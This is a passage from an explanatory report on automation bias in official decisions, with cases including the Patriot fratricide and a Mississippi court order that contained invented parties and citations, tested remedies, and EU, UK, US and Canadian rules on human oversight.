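In its 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war. If the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be false. Crews who had trained mainly with real threats would not expect that many. The board criticised the poor identification equipment and the lack of shared information. It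 concluded that the system had operated too automatically and that crews had learned to trust it.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to automation bias, because people could have rejected a wrong classification and did not. But the crew that fired on the Tornado had very little other evidence to weigh against the classification, and they believed a missile was heading for them. The officers who sent the crew out without communications, and the people who knew about the misclassified tracks, had much more time to prevent the shooting.

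### A court order with invented plaintiffs

The systems in Michigan and Australia drew false conclusions from real records. A language model can also supply facts that appear in no record. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order blocking a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and universities. One of his law clerks had used Perplexity, a search service built on language models, to help draft the order.

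The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, described the result in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* on 22 October 2026. The table draws on Robinson's (2026) account of the opinion, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The middle column shows where a reader could have found each mistake.

| Error in the order of 20 July | Where to check | In the corrected order? |
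|---|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties | The complaint | Removed |
| Two officials named as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them | The complaint | Removed |
| Four phrases falsely quoted from the law | The text of the law | Removed |
| Declarations from four people who do not appear in the record | The list of filings | Removed |
| A claim, without evidence, that three institutions had cancelled programmes | The complaint and evidence | Removed |
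| A Fourth Circuit case that does not exist | Any legal database | Still there |

These errors were far easier to check than an omission in a summary. According to the state's motion, as quoted by Law&Crime, the order named 12 plaintiffs, so only one of them belonged in the case. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the others included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. The list may have looked right at a glance because such groups could plausibly oppose the law, but anyone who compared it with the complaint would have quickly seen the problem.

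Wingate explained what had happened only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October 2025. Grassley (2025) listed the false parties, the misquoted law, the unsupported facts and the four missing declarants. In his reply, Wingate (2025) said that the clerk had used Perplexity only as a "foundational drafting assistant", to bring together public information from the case docket. He said that his chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that someone had posted this early draft by mistake before it was reviewed. He said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight".

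If that is accurate, only the clerk might have shown automation bias, by keeping the tool's text although the complaint was at hand. Even that isn't certain, because the clerk may have planned to check the early draft later. The judge could not have given the draft too much weight if he never reviewed it. The failure occurred between drafting and publishing, where nothing prevented an unreviewed file from becoming a court order.

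### The "clerical" defence

The state pointed out the errors on 22 July 2025, two days after the order. The next day, the court replaced the order with a corrected version dated 20 July and removed the original from public view. The state asked the court to restore the original and explain the mistakes, but Wingate refused on 1 August. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he attributed the problems only to "clerical errors".

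He later explained what he had meant by the word in a letter to the courts' administrative office. He wrote that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm certain information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome. That is plausible for the list of plaintiffs, because naming the wrong students' union does not change whether a law is constitutional, but it is much less plausible for the cancelled programmes. A judge may grant an emergency order only if the people asking for it are likely to suffer harm that a court can't repair later, and programmes that universities have already cancelled would be strong evidence of such harm. If the order was equally justified without that evidence, the judge needed to explain why.

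The appeals court similarly objected that Wingate had cut the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, according to passages reproduced in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). At the appeal hearing in August 2026, Judge Jerry Smith had asked whether anyone could be confident that the false material had not affected the reasoning, Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reported.

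The invented case is even harder to reconcile with Wingate's account. The corrected order still cited "Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk", supposedly a 1974 decision. Either the usual review, which includes citation software, failed to catch it, or the chambers skipped that review for the second time in four days, this time knowing that the draft was unreliable. Wingate's letter does not mention the case.

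The news site Mississippi Today questioned the false citation in July 2025, and a legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), repeated the point on 30 July. In August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court has decided the case. In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi wrote that it had found the law at odds with the First Amendment "upon proof". The order also incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, so the invented case that journalists had already found became part of a third order. According to the opening of the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), that court learned of the false citation at oral argument, 13 months after the first public report.

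The state was the best safeguard in this case, since it checked the order within two days. But its motion listed the false parties and facts, and the chambers seem to have corrected only those errors without checking the rest of the order. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases. Staff trying to print the Norfolk case would have discovered that it did not exist.

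### Why the appeals court chose a new judge

Vance and Bose (2026) report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* that the state had asked for a different judge, partly because of the AI-assisted order. Before the hearing, the appeals court had told the lawyers to be ready to discuss reassignment. Appeals courts rarely take a case away from a judge, but the Fifth Circuit found that this case met both of its tests for doing so.

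One of those tests has three factors. The court first asked whether Wingate would find it hard to put aside his earlier views. It thought he would, since any judge might be tempted after such an embarrassment to prove that the original result had been right. Second, it expected the public's respect for the courts to suffer if the same judge decided the case again on entirely different facts and law. Finally, it found that the benefits of reassigning the case outweighed the work of having someone new learn it.

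The reversal also rested on mistakes that Wingate could have made without AI. Smith wrote that Wingate misread Supreme Court precedent and accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. Smith suggests, with some sarcasm, that an "AI agent" might have been responsible for the legal analysis too, but the only direct evidence of invented material in the injunction is the citation it took from the earlier order. Smith's harshest passages had the support of two of the three judges. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which cancels the injunction and sends the case to another judge.

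The appeals court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. Lawyers who submit invented citations can face fines and disciplinary referrals, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) had sanctioned one earlier the same year over fabricated quotations and assertions. The teachers, students and parents who brought *Fitch* lost an injunction that had protected them for 14 months and have to argue for a new one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), the blocked parts of the law will take effect a week after the deadline for a rehearing request passes, or after the court refuses one.

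### Other rulings with invented material

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion the same day that Wingate replaced his order. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the opinion contained fake quotations and misstated the outcomes of some earlier cases. Neals told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Both judges said the decisions had not gone through their usual review, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

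That explanation makes the two failures look alike, but it comes from the judges themselves, and nobody outside their chambers seems to have tested it. It also makes the review process look sound. If review works whenever someone remembers to do it, the remedy is to block publication until a review is done. But if reviewers read the drafts and missed the errors, that would only delay the same result. The Norfolk citation is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, at least in Mississippi.

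In Georgia, a trial judge refused to reopen a divorce case and signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as the winning side's lawyer does in many state courts. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that a language model had produced the citations but could not be sure. A chambers rule on AI would not have helped, because the judge may not have known that a machine had written any of the order, but looking up the two cases would have revealed the error.

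### How many failures go undetected

The Washington Times (2025) reported in August that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, contained nearly 250 court cases with material invented by AI. Only four involved rulings by judges: one each by Wingate and Neals, one from Georgia and one from India. These counts do not measure how careful judges are compared with the people who appear before them.

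Fewer people look for mistakes in a ruling than in a lawyer's filing, where the other side gains by exposing them. The winner has no reason to question the ruling, and the loser may hesitate to accuse a judge who will decide the rest of the case. According to Charlotin, the errors in New Jersey came to light when lawyers tried to cite the opinion in a different case. Otherwise, it might still be standing. In Mississippi, the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached the original order to a later motion, since Wingate had removed it from public access.

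The true number of rulings with invented material therefore can't be estimated from the four that are known. If people detect four in every five, the true number is five, but if they detect one in a hundred, it is 400. Later counts don't solve the problem, because a rise may come from more errors or from more people looking for them. By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit had counted 239 cases of invented material from American lawyers alone in Charlotin's database, but by then lawyers had also been widely warned to check their opponents' citations.

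The errors that people detect probably also differ in kind from the ones they miss. People can easily prove that a cited case does not exist or that a named plaintiff never sued. But if a model's summary gives too little weight to one witness, the judgment may contain no false sentence to find. Robodebt and MiDAS came to light partly because they made the same mistake about thousands of people, who could find one another and sue together. When a caseworker accepts a wrong flag once a month, the errors do not form a pattern like this.

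Inquiries can also make warnings look more decisive than they seemed at the time. Investigators search the archives of an agency that has failed and find a warning that proved correct. Nobody does the same search in agencies where a lawyer objected, managers went ahead and nothing went wrong, so these cases don't show how often an ignored objection leads to disaster. The legal advice in Australia is an exception, because it concerned whether the scheme was lawful, which the department needed to know however well the system worked.

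One well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. The corrected order in Mississippi shows that a court can publish an invented citation even after someone has warned it that the draft is full of errors.

Finding out how often these failures happen requires checking decisions that nobody has complained about. Michigan's review came close, because it covered fraud findings whether or not the claimant had appealed, but it did not cover frauds the system missed. A court system could check for invented citations by drawing 300 orders at random and looking up every case they cite. If all the cases existed, the share of all orders citing an invented case would very probably be below 1%.

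## Ways of improving reliance that have been tested

A remedy for automation bias has to help people catch wrong advice without making them reject too much right advice. In the earlier arithmetic, *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that people follow and *b* the share of wrong advice that they override. A remedy therefore changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*) × (rise in *b*) − *p* × (fall in *a*).

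Anything that makes people more suspicious of automated advice tends to make them reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Researchers who report only that people followed less wrong advice therefore leave out the correct advice that people also rejected.

Most of the experiments used students, online workers or doctors as stand-ins for officials. Ranked from the strongest evidence of a benefit to the weakest, the remedies are:

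1. Warnings attached to particular answers, which helped doctors in a randomised trial.
2. Deciding before seeing the advice, or waiting for it, which helped online workers reject wrong advice but did not improve their overall results.
3. Teaching people about automation bias, which reduced one kind of error among students.
4. Practice with a system that fails, which reduced the other kind of error in an experiment with 24 people.
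5. Accountability for accuracy, which had mixed results with students and pilots.
6. Showing advice selectively, which researchers have only simulated with data from a court.
7. Planting known errors, which airports do routinely but whose effect on officials who review automated advice is unknown.
8. Explanations, which did not improve police officers' decisions and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

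### Warnings attached to particular answers

A 20-hour course on AI did not protect doctors in Pakistan from errors in a language model's advice. The course taught them what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, then gave 44 of these doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

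The doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the loss occurred in the three altered cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. No group worked without ChatGPT, so a doctor who rejected a wrong recommendation could still score lower because they had no correct one to use. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that trained doctors still did much worse when the advice was bad.

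The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 doctors trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged results from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

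The trial tested both kinds of information together, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect. A statement about ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The traffic light also costs little, since a few extra model queries are much cheaper than an official's time.

The warnings would help less with a system that made fewer errors. Suppose the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, where it would average about 15 points. If the system were wrong in only 5% of cases, the same warnings would raise the average score by less than 0.8 points. False alarms could easily lower scores by 0.8 points in the other 95% of cases, which would cancel the gain.

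Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, perhaps because many published sources repeat it, the other models may make the same mistake and show a green light for the answer. The official would then have more reason to trust the wrong answer than if there were no light.

### How far results from doctors apply to officials

The two trials resemble officials' work more closely than most laboratory experiments do, because the participants were trained professionals who read a language model's text and were free to ignore it. Their training also resembled the Pakistani judges' targeted course, so the doctors' results are a reason to doubt that the course protected those judges from JudgeGPT's mistakes.

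The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. The doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and half the cases came with bad advice, a far higher share than an agency would accept. A caseworker with less time and a more accurate system might check the advice much less. But in court, the losing side may point out a mistake the judge missed.

The cases also had answers that experts could agree on. A traffic light for a bail recommendation could not be checked against such an answer, because the right decision depends partly on how much risk the court should tolerate. Officials could use traffic lights more safely for questions of fact and law, such as whether a summary matches the file or a cited case supports the claim.

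### Deciding before seeing the advice, and other delays

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Clinicians use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with people receiving automated advice. Some participants had to record their own answer before they saw the advice and could then change it. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear, and still others saw it only if they clicked a button.

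The 199 participants were online workers who looked at pictures of meals, chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and then chose a replacement. A simulated system that was right 75% of the time gave advice with an explanation. In two comparison designs, participants saw this advice immediately. One of these designs also included a message about the system's confidence when it was unsure. Another comparison group got no advice. The table shows results for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

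| | No advice | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the system when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions clearly helped people reject wrong advice, although people with no advice still did much better in those cases. But overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the system was right. The system was right in three-quarters of the cases, so this small loss nearly cancelled the large gain in the rest. If both changes stayed the same size with a system that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by almost 4 percentage points.

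Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing functions, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer first works better than waiting. Only about 47 people used each design, too few to detect a modest difference. The confidence message made no significant difference, so the evidence for showing a system's own uncertainty is weaker than the evidence for the traffic light.

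Recording an answer first also keeps officials in practice, which would address Bainbridge's worry about lost skill, and gives the agency a record of what they thought before the advice could influence them. But officials must then decide every case themselves, so the advice saves them little work. A 30-second wait takes less time, about 20 minutes a day for someone who handles 40 files, but officials can spend it on something other than the case, such as email.

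Committing to an answer could also encourage selective adherence, because the official has a position to defend. Officials using a language model would need to record their view outside the question they give it, because otherwise the model's answer may simply match that view.

Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than advice shown at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing functions slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an agency that chooses the design its staff prefer may choose the one with which they catch fewer errors. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load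 and reduce performance.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the system was wrong, those people improved from 2% to 11% correct on the complete answer, which included the replacement ingredient. The others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups got much better at choosing which ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively. The forcing functions therefore seem to have helped people in both groups notice the error, but fewer could work out what to do instead.

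### Teaching people about automation bias

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid alerted them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

In the first experiment, the aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students who watched the instruments without an aid missed 0.18. But students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 out of 100, against 83.7), because the aid was usually right.

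The second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some learned in training that they could check the aid against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to prevent them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

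Six of those instructions were wrong. Crews with the ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of them, those who had to verify followed 3.31, and those who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Neither the "Verify" message nor a second crew member made a detectable difference, which suggests that reminders and second signatures may not help much in offices that rely on them.

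The lesson did not reduce the number of events that students missed when the aid did not alert them, and they still followed about 43% of the aid's wrong instructions. So *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* may be right that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, even though training can reduce it. The students took the test soon after the lesson, whereas officials would have to remember it for months.

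A lesson of this kind is one of the cheapest remedies, and an agency could easily test it. The agency would need to count how many correct recommendations trained staff reject, as well as how many wrong ones, because a lesson about the dangers of automation could make staff doubt all automated advice.

### Practice with a system that fails

An agency can let people see a system fail instead of telling them that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid miss faults during training, while the others only heard that it might fail.

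Those who had experienced the missed alarms later watched the process more closely and missed fewer faults when the aid gave no alarm. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and followed wrong ones as often. They seem to have learned to guard only against the kind of failure they had seen. This fits Skitka's results, in which a lecture reduced errors from wrong instructions but did not help students notice problems the aid had failed to flag.

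Training for a fraud unit should therefore include both a file that the system wrongly flags and a fraudulent one that it doesn't flag. This would take preparation but little staff time. The experiment had only 24 participants, none of them officials, so it gives a reason to try the idea but little basis for predicting a particular benefit.

Early success may have the opposite effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

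| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. All the readers had first seen ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much those contributed to the errors. The possibility that they did is still a reason not to introduce a tool to officials with a demonstration in which it makes no mistakes.

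### Accountability for being right

In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors (a correlation of 0.66 with following wrong instructions). Making staff responsible for whether their decisions are right might therefore help, since agreeing with the system would not protect them if a decision was wrong. But if an agency checks only whether staff followed procedure, accepting the recommendation may be their safest choice, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

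In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated cockpit. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit for 52 students who identified friends and enemies in simulated combat. They made more errors when their aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared when the researchers held the students accountable.

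The result with professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some glass-cockpit pilots that they would be accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, but the feeling may also just be more common among careful pilots. In that case, an agency would gain more by hiring conscientious people than by announcing an accountability policy.

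Courts and welfare offices also face the selective labels problem, which the simulators avoid. A court can see whether a released defendant reoffends, for example, but not whether a detained defendant would have. Holding officials accountable only for visible mistakes can make them defer more to the advice, as happened when American judges followed more recommendations to detain just before elections. An agency could avoid this imbalance by scoring officials on a sample of old files whose answers experts have agreed on, though this would take experts' time.

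### Showing advice only where it should help

An agency can also withhold advice from officials in the cases where it tends to make their decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive a rule for doing this from trial data. Let *x* stand for facts known before the decision, such as a defendant's risk scores. For each kind of case, calculate

δ(*x*) = [P(*D* = 0, *Y* = 1) − P(*D* = 0, *Y* = 0)] with advice − [P(*D* = 0, *Y* = 1) − P(*D* = 0, *Y* = 0)] without advice.

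This is the earlier formula for the change in the misclassification rate, applied separately to each kind of case. As before, *D* = 0 means release on a signature, and *Y* = 1 means that the person would do something bad if released this way. The unobservable term still cancels because advice was randomly assigned among cases of each kind. The agency should show the advice only where δ(*x*) is below zero, which means that the advice reduces mistakes.

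| Invented numbers | Cases | Change in mistakes with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk scores | 700 | +14 |
| High risk scores | 300 | −9 |

In this example, showing the advice in every case adds 5 mistakes, so the tool would look slightly harmful in a simple trial. Showing it only for high scores removes 9 mistakes. A court that considers a needless demand for cash twice as bad as a wrong release can double the two terms that contain *Y* = 0, which may produce a different rule.

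Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to new crimes in the 1,891 Dane County cases. They considered only rules that move in one direction as the scores rise, so a rule could not show the printout at a score of 3, hide it at 4 and show it again at 5. A more flexible rule might fit the data better, but it would be harder to estimate reliably from so few cases.

The result was the rule described earlier, which shows the judge the printout only when several risks are high and so withholds it in the vast majority of cases. It gains about 1 percentage point. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should simply follow the recommendation. They recommended this only where it would reduce mistakes even under the worst assumptions about defendants whose behaviour nobody could observe. This second rule also applied only to people with several high scores, and the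 guaranteed improvement was 0.4 points.

Even the 1-point gain may be an overestimate. The researchers picked the rule because it did best in these cases, and rules chosen that way usually do somewhat worse in new ones. No court has tried the rule, and judges might respond to it differently than they did in the trial. There, a judge could infer nothing from a missing printout because printouts were assigned at random. Under the selective rule, the judge would soon learn that a printout means danger and that a missing one means relative safety.

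The rule would also hide most of the recommendations for release. The judge tended to move towards the recommendation on the printout, so showing mainly recommendations of cash bail would probably lead to harsher decisions. Selective advice ranks low here for these reasons, although the data on it come from a real judge and real defendants.

### Planting known errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require the system (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

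A benefits agency could do the same with wrong recommendations. Suppose a fraud system is wrong in one file out of 100, and the agency adds four files with planted errors to every 96 real ones. Reviewers would then see an error about once in every 20 files, which should make it easier to stay alert for them. The agency could also estimate *b*, which it can't do from its ordinary records. If a reviewer catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

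Planting errors has worked well for measuring reliance, and many of the experiments described here depend on it, but that does not show whether it makes officials more alert. Success at airports would not prove that the method works in an office, because airport screeners search an image for a weapon, while a caseworker has to judge whether a system's conclusion fits the evidence.

The planted errors also need to be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that the projected weapons sometimes look wrong, because the image has visible flaws or the weapon and bag are an implausible combination, and that this could make the system less effective. Caseworkers might similarly learn to recognise a fake claimant's file without getting better at spotting a mistaken flag. The agency would also have to pay for the extra reviews and make sure no planted recommendation affected a real person.

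### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help officials see when a system's reasoning is wrong. But checking every explanation takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

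Buçinca and colleagues' experiment can't show how much harm explanations do, because everyone who saw advice could also see an explanation. The two police experiments described earlier tested explanations more directly, on people with experience of the job, and neither found that explanations improved decisions.

The form of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists different kinds of explanation from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and better reliance on the advice. A list of possible diagnoses, although a familiar format for doctors, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

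This may be because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan, while a list gives several plausible answers and little to check. That would fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only so far as they let people verify the answer. Step-by-step reasoning could help a caseworker if every step pointed to a page in the file. Without those references, the extra detail might only make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, long replies full of claims were more persuasive.

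## Rules and institutional checks on automated advice

Most laws on automated decisions rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Some require only that a person take part in the decision, while others also require that person to understand the output and be able to reverse it. Few require an agency to show that its reviewers notice errors.

### The EU AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, hiring, education and public administration. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

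- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output, especially when it gives recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

An official could meet this whole description and still miss most wrong recommendations. A developer might use an on-screen message to keep people aware of automation bias, but the word "Verify" made no detectable difference in Skitka's simulated aircraft. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act makes the provider, usually the developer, responsible for enabling awareness, and divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the organisations that use the systems. A developer can improve the screen, but it is the wrong organisation to deal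 with some causes of the bias, because only the agency can reduce a caseload or stop punishing staff for overrides.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if the double check would be disproportionate. If each reviewer alone would catch 20% of false matches, two working independently would catch 36%, but the total would stay close to 20% if the second mostly trusted the first.

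Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Regulators have yet to settle how to test whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists, but has to give reviewers some wrong recommendations to find out whether they use it when they should.

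### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. On a narrow reading, an organisation could avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

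The EU's Court of Justice rejected one version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

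The court considered three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to be solely automated, and it had to affect the person significantly. It held that the term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore counted as the decision when the lender drew strongly on it.

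The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how the scoring worked.

The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office whose staff nearly always follow a score from another body. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision. When police and criminal courts process data to deal with crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR.

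A high rate of agreement with automated advice is a poor test of whether staff have handed over the decision, as the earlier example of three invented offices showed. If courts relied on that test, an agency might encourage a few arbitrary overrides to show that its staff think for themselves, which would make its decisions worse.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK took a more permissive approach on 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D replaced its version of Article 22. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Organisations that make significant decisions automatically must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain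 human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

These rules treat a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains the test and will inform a statutory code. Similar provisions cover the police and intelligence services. In recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

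Authority is the easier half of that test to check. The clerk with ninety seconds per file has full authority to reject the advice but no time to find a reason. The rules also give organisations an incentive to exaggerate their human review, because the safeguards apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* says that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective oversight. Those were employers choosing staff, so public agencies may do better or worse.

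### Graded duties in the United States and Canada

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using systems that did not meet the requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

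The memo's testing and monitoring requirements could reveal that a tool is flawed even if reviewers never notice its mistakes. But the memo does not bind state courts or county agencies, so it does not cover Dane County's bail hearings or Allegheny County's hotline. It also excludes national security systems such as the Patriot.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government introduced in 2019, applies when a system makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, and it publishes the results. Level I covers decisions with brief, reversible effects, and level IV covers decisions with permanent effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Requirements for expert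 review, training and approval also become stricter at higher levels.

Scaling the duties this way puts officials' time where mistakes do the most harm. Officials may still fail to prevent those mistakes because, by the earlier arithmetic, overrides can easily make a very accurate system's results worse. For such a system, the directive's requirements for testing and review matter more than an official's final approval.

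### Rules for judges

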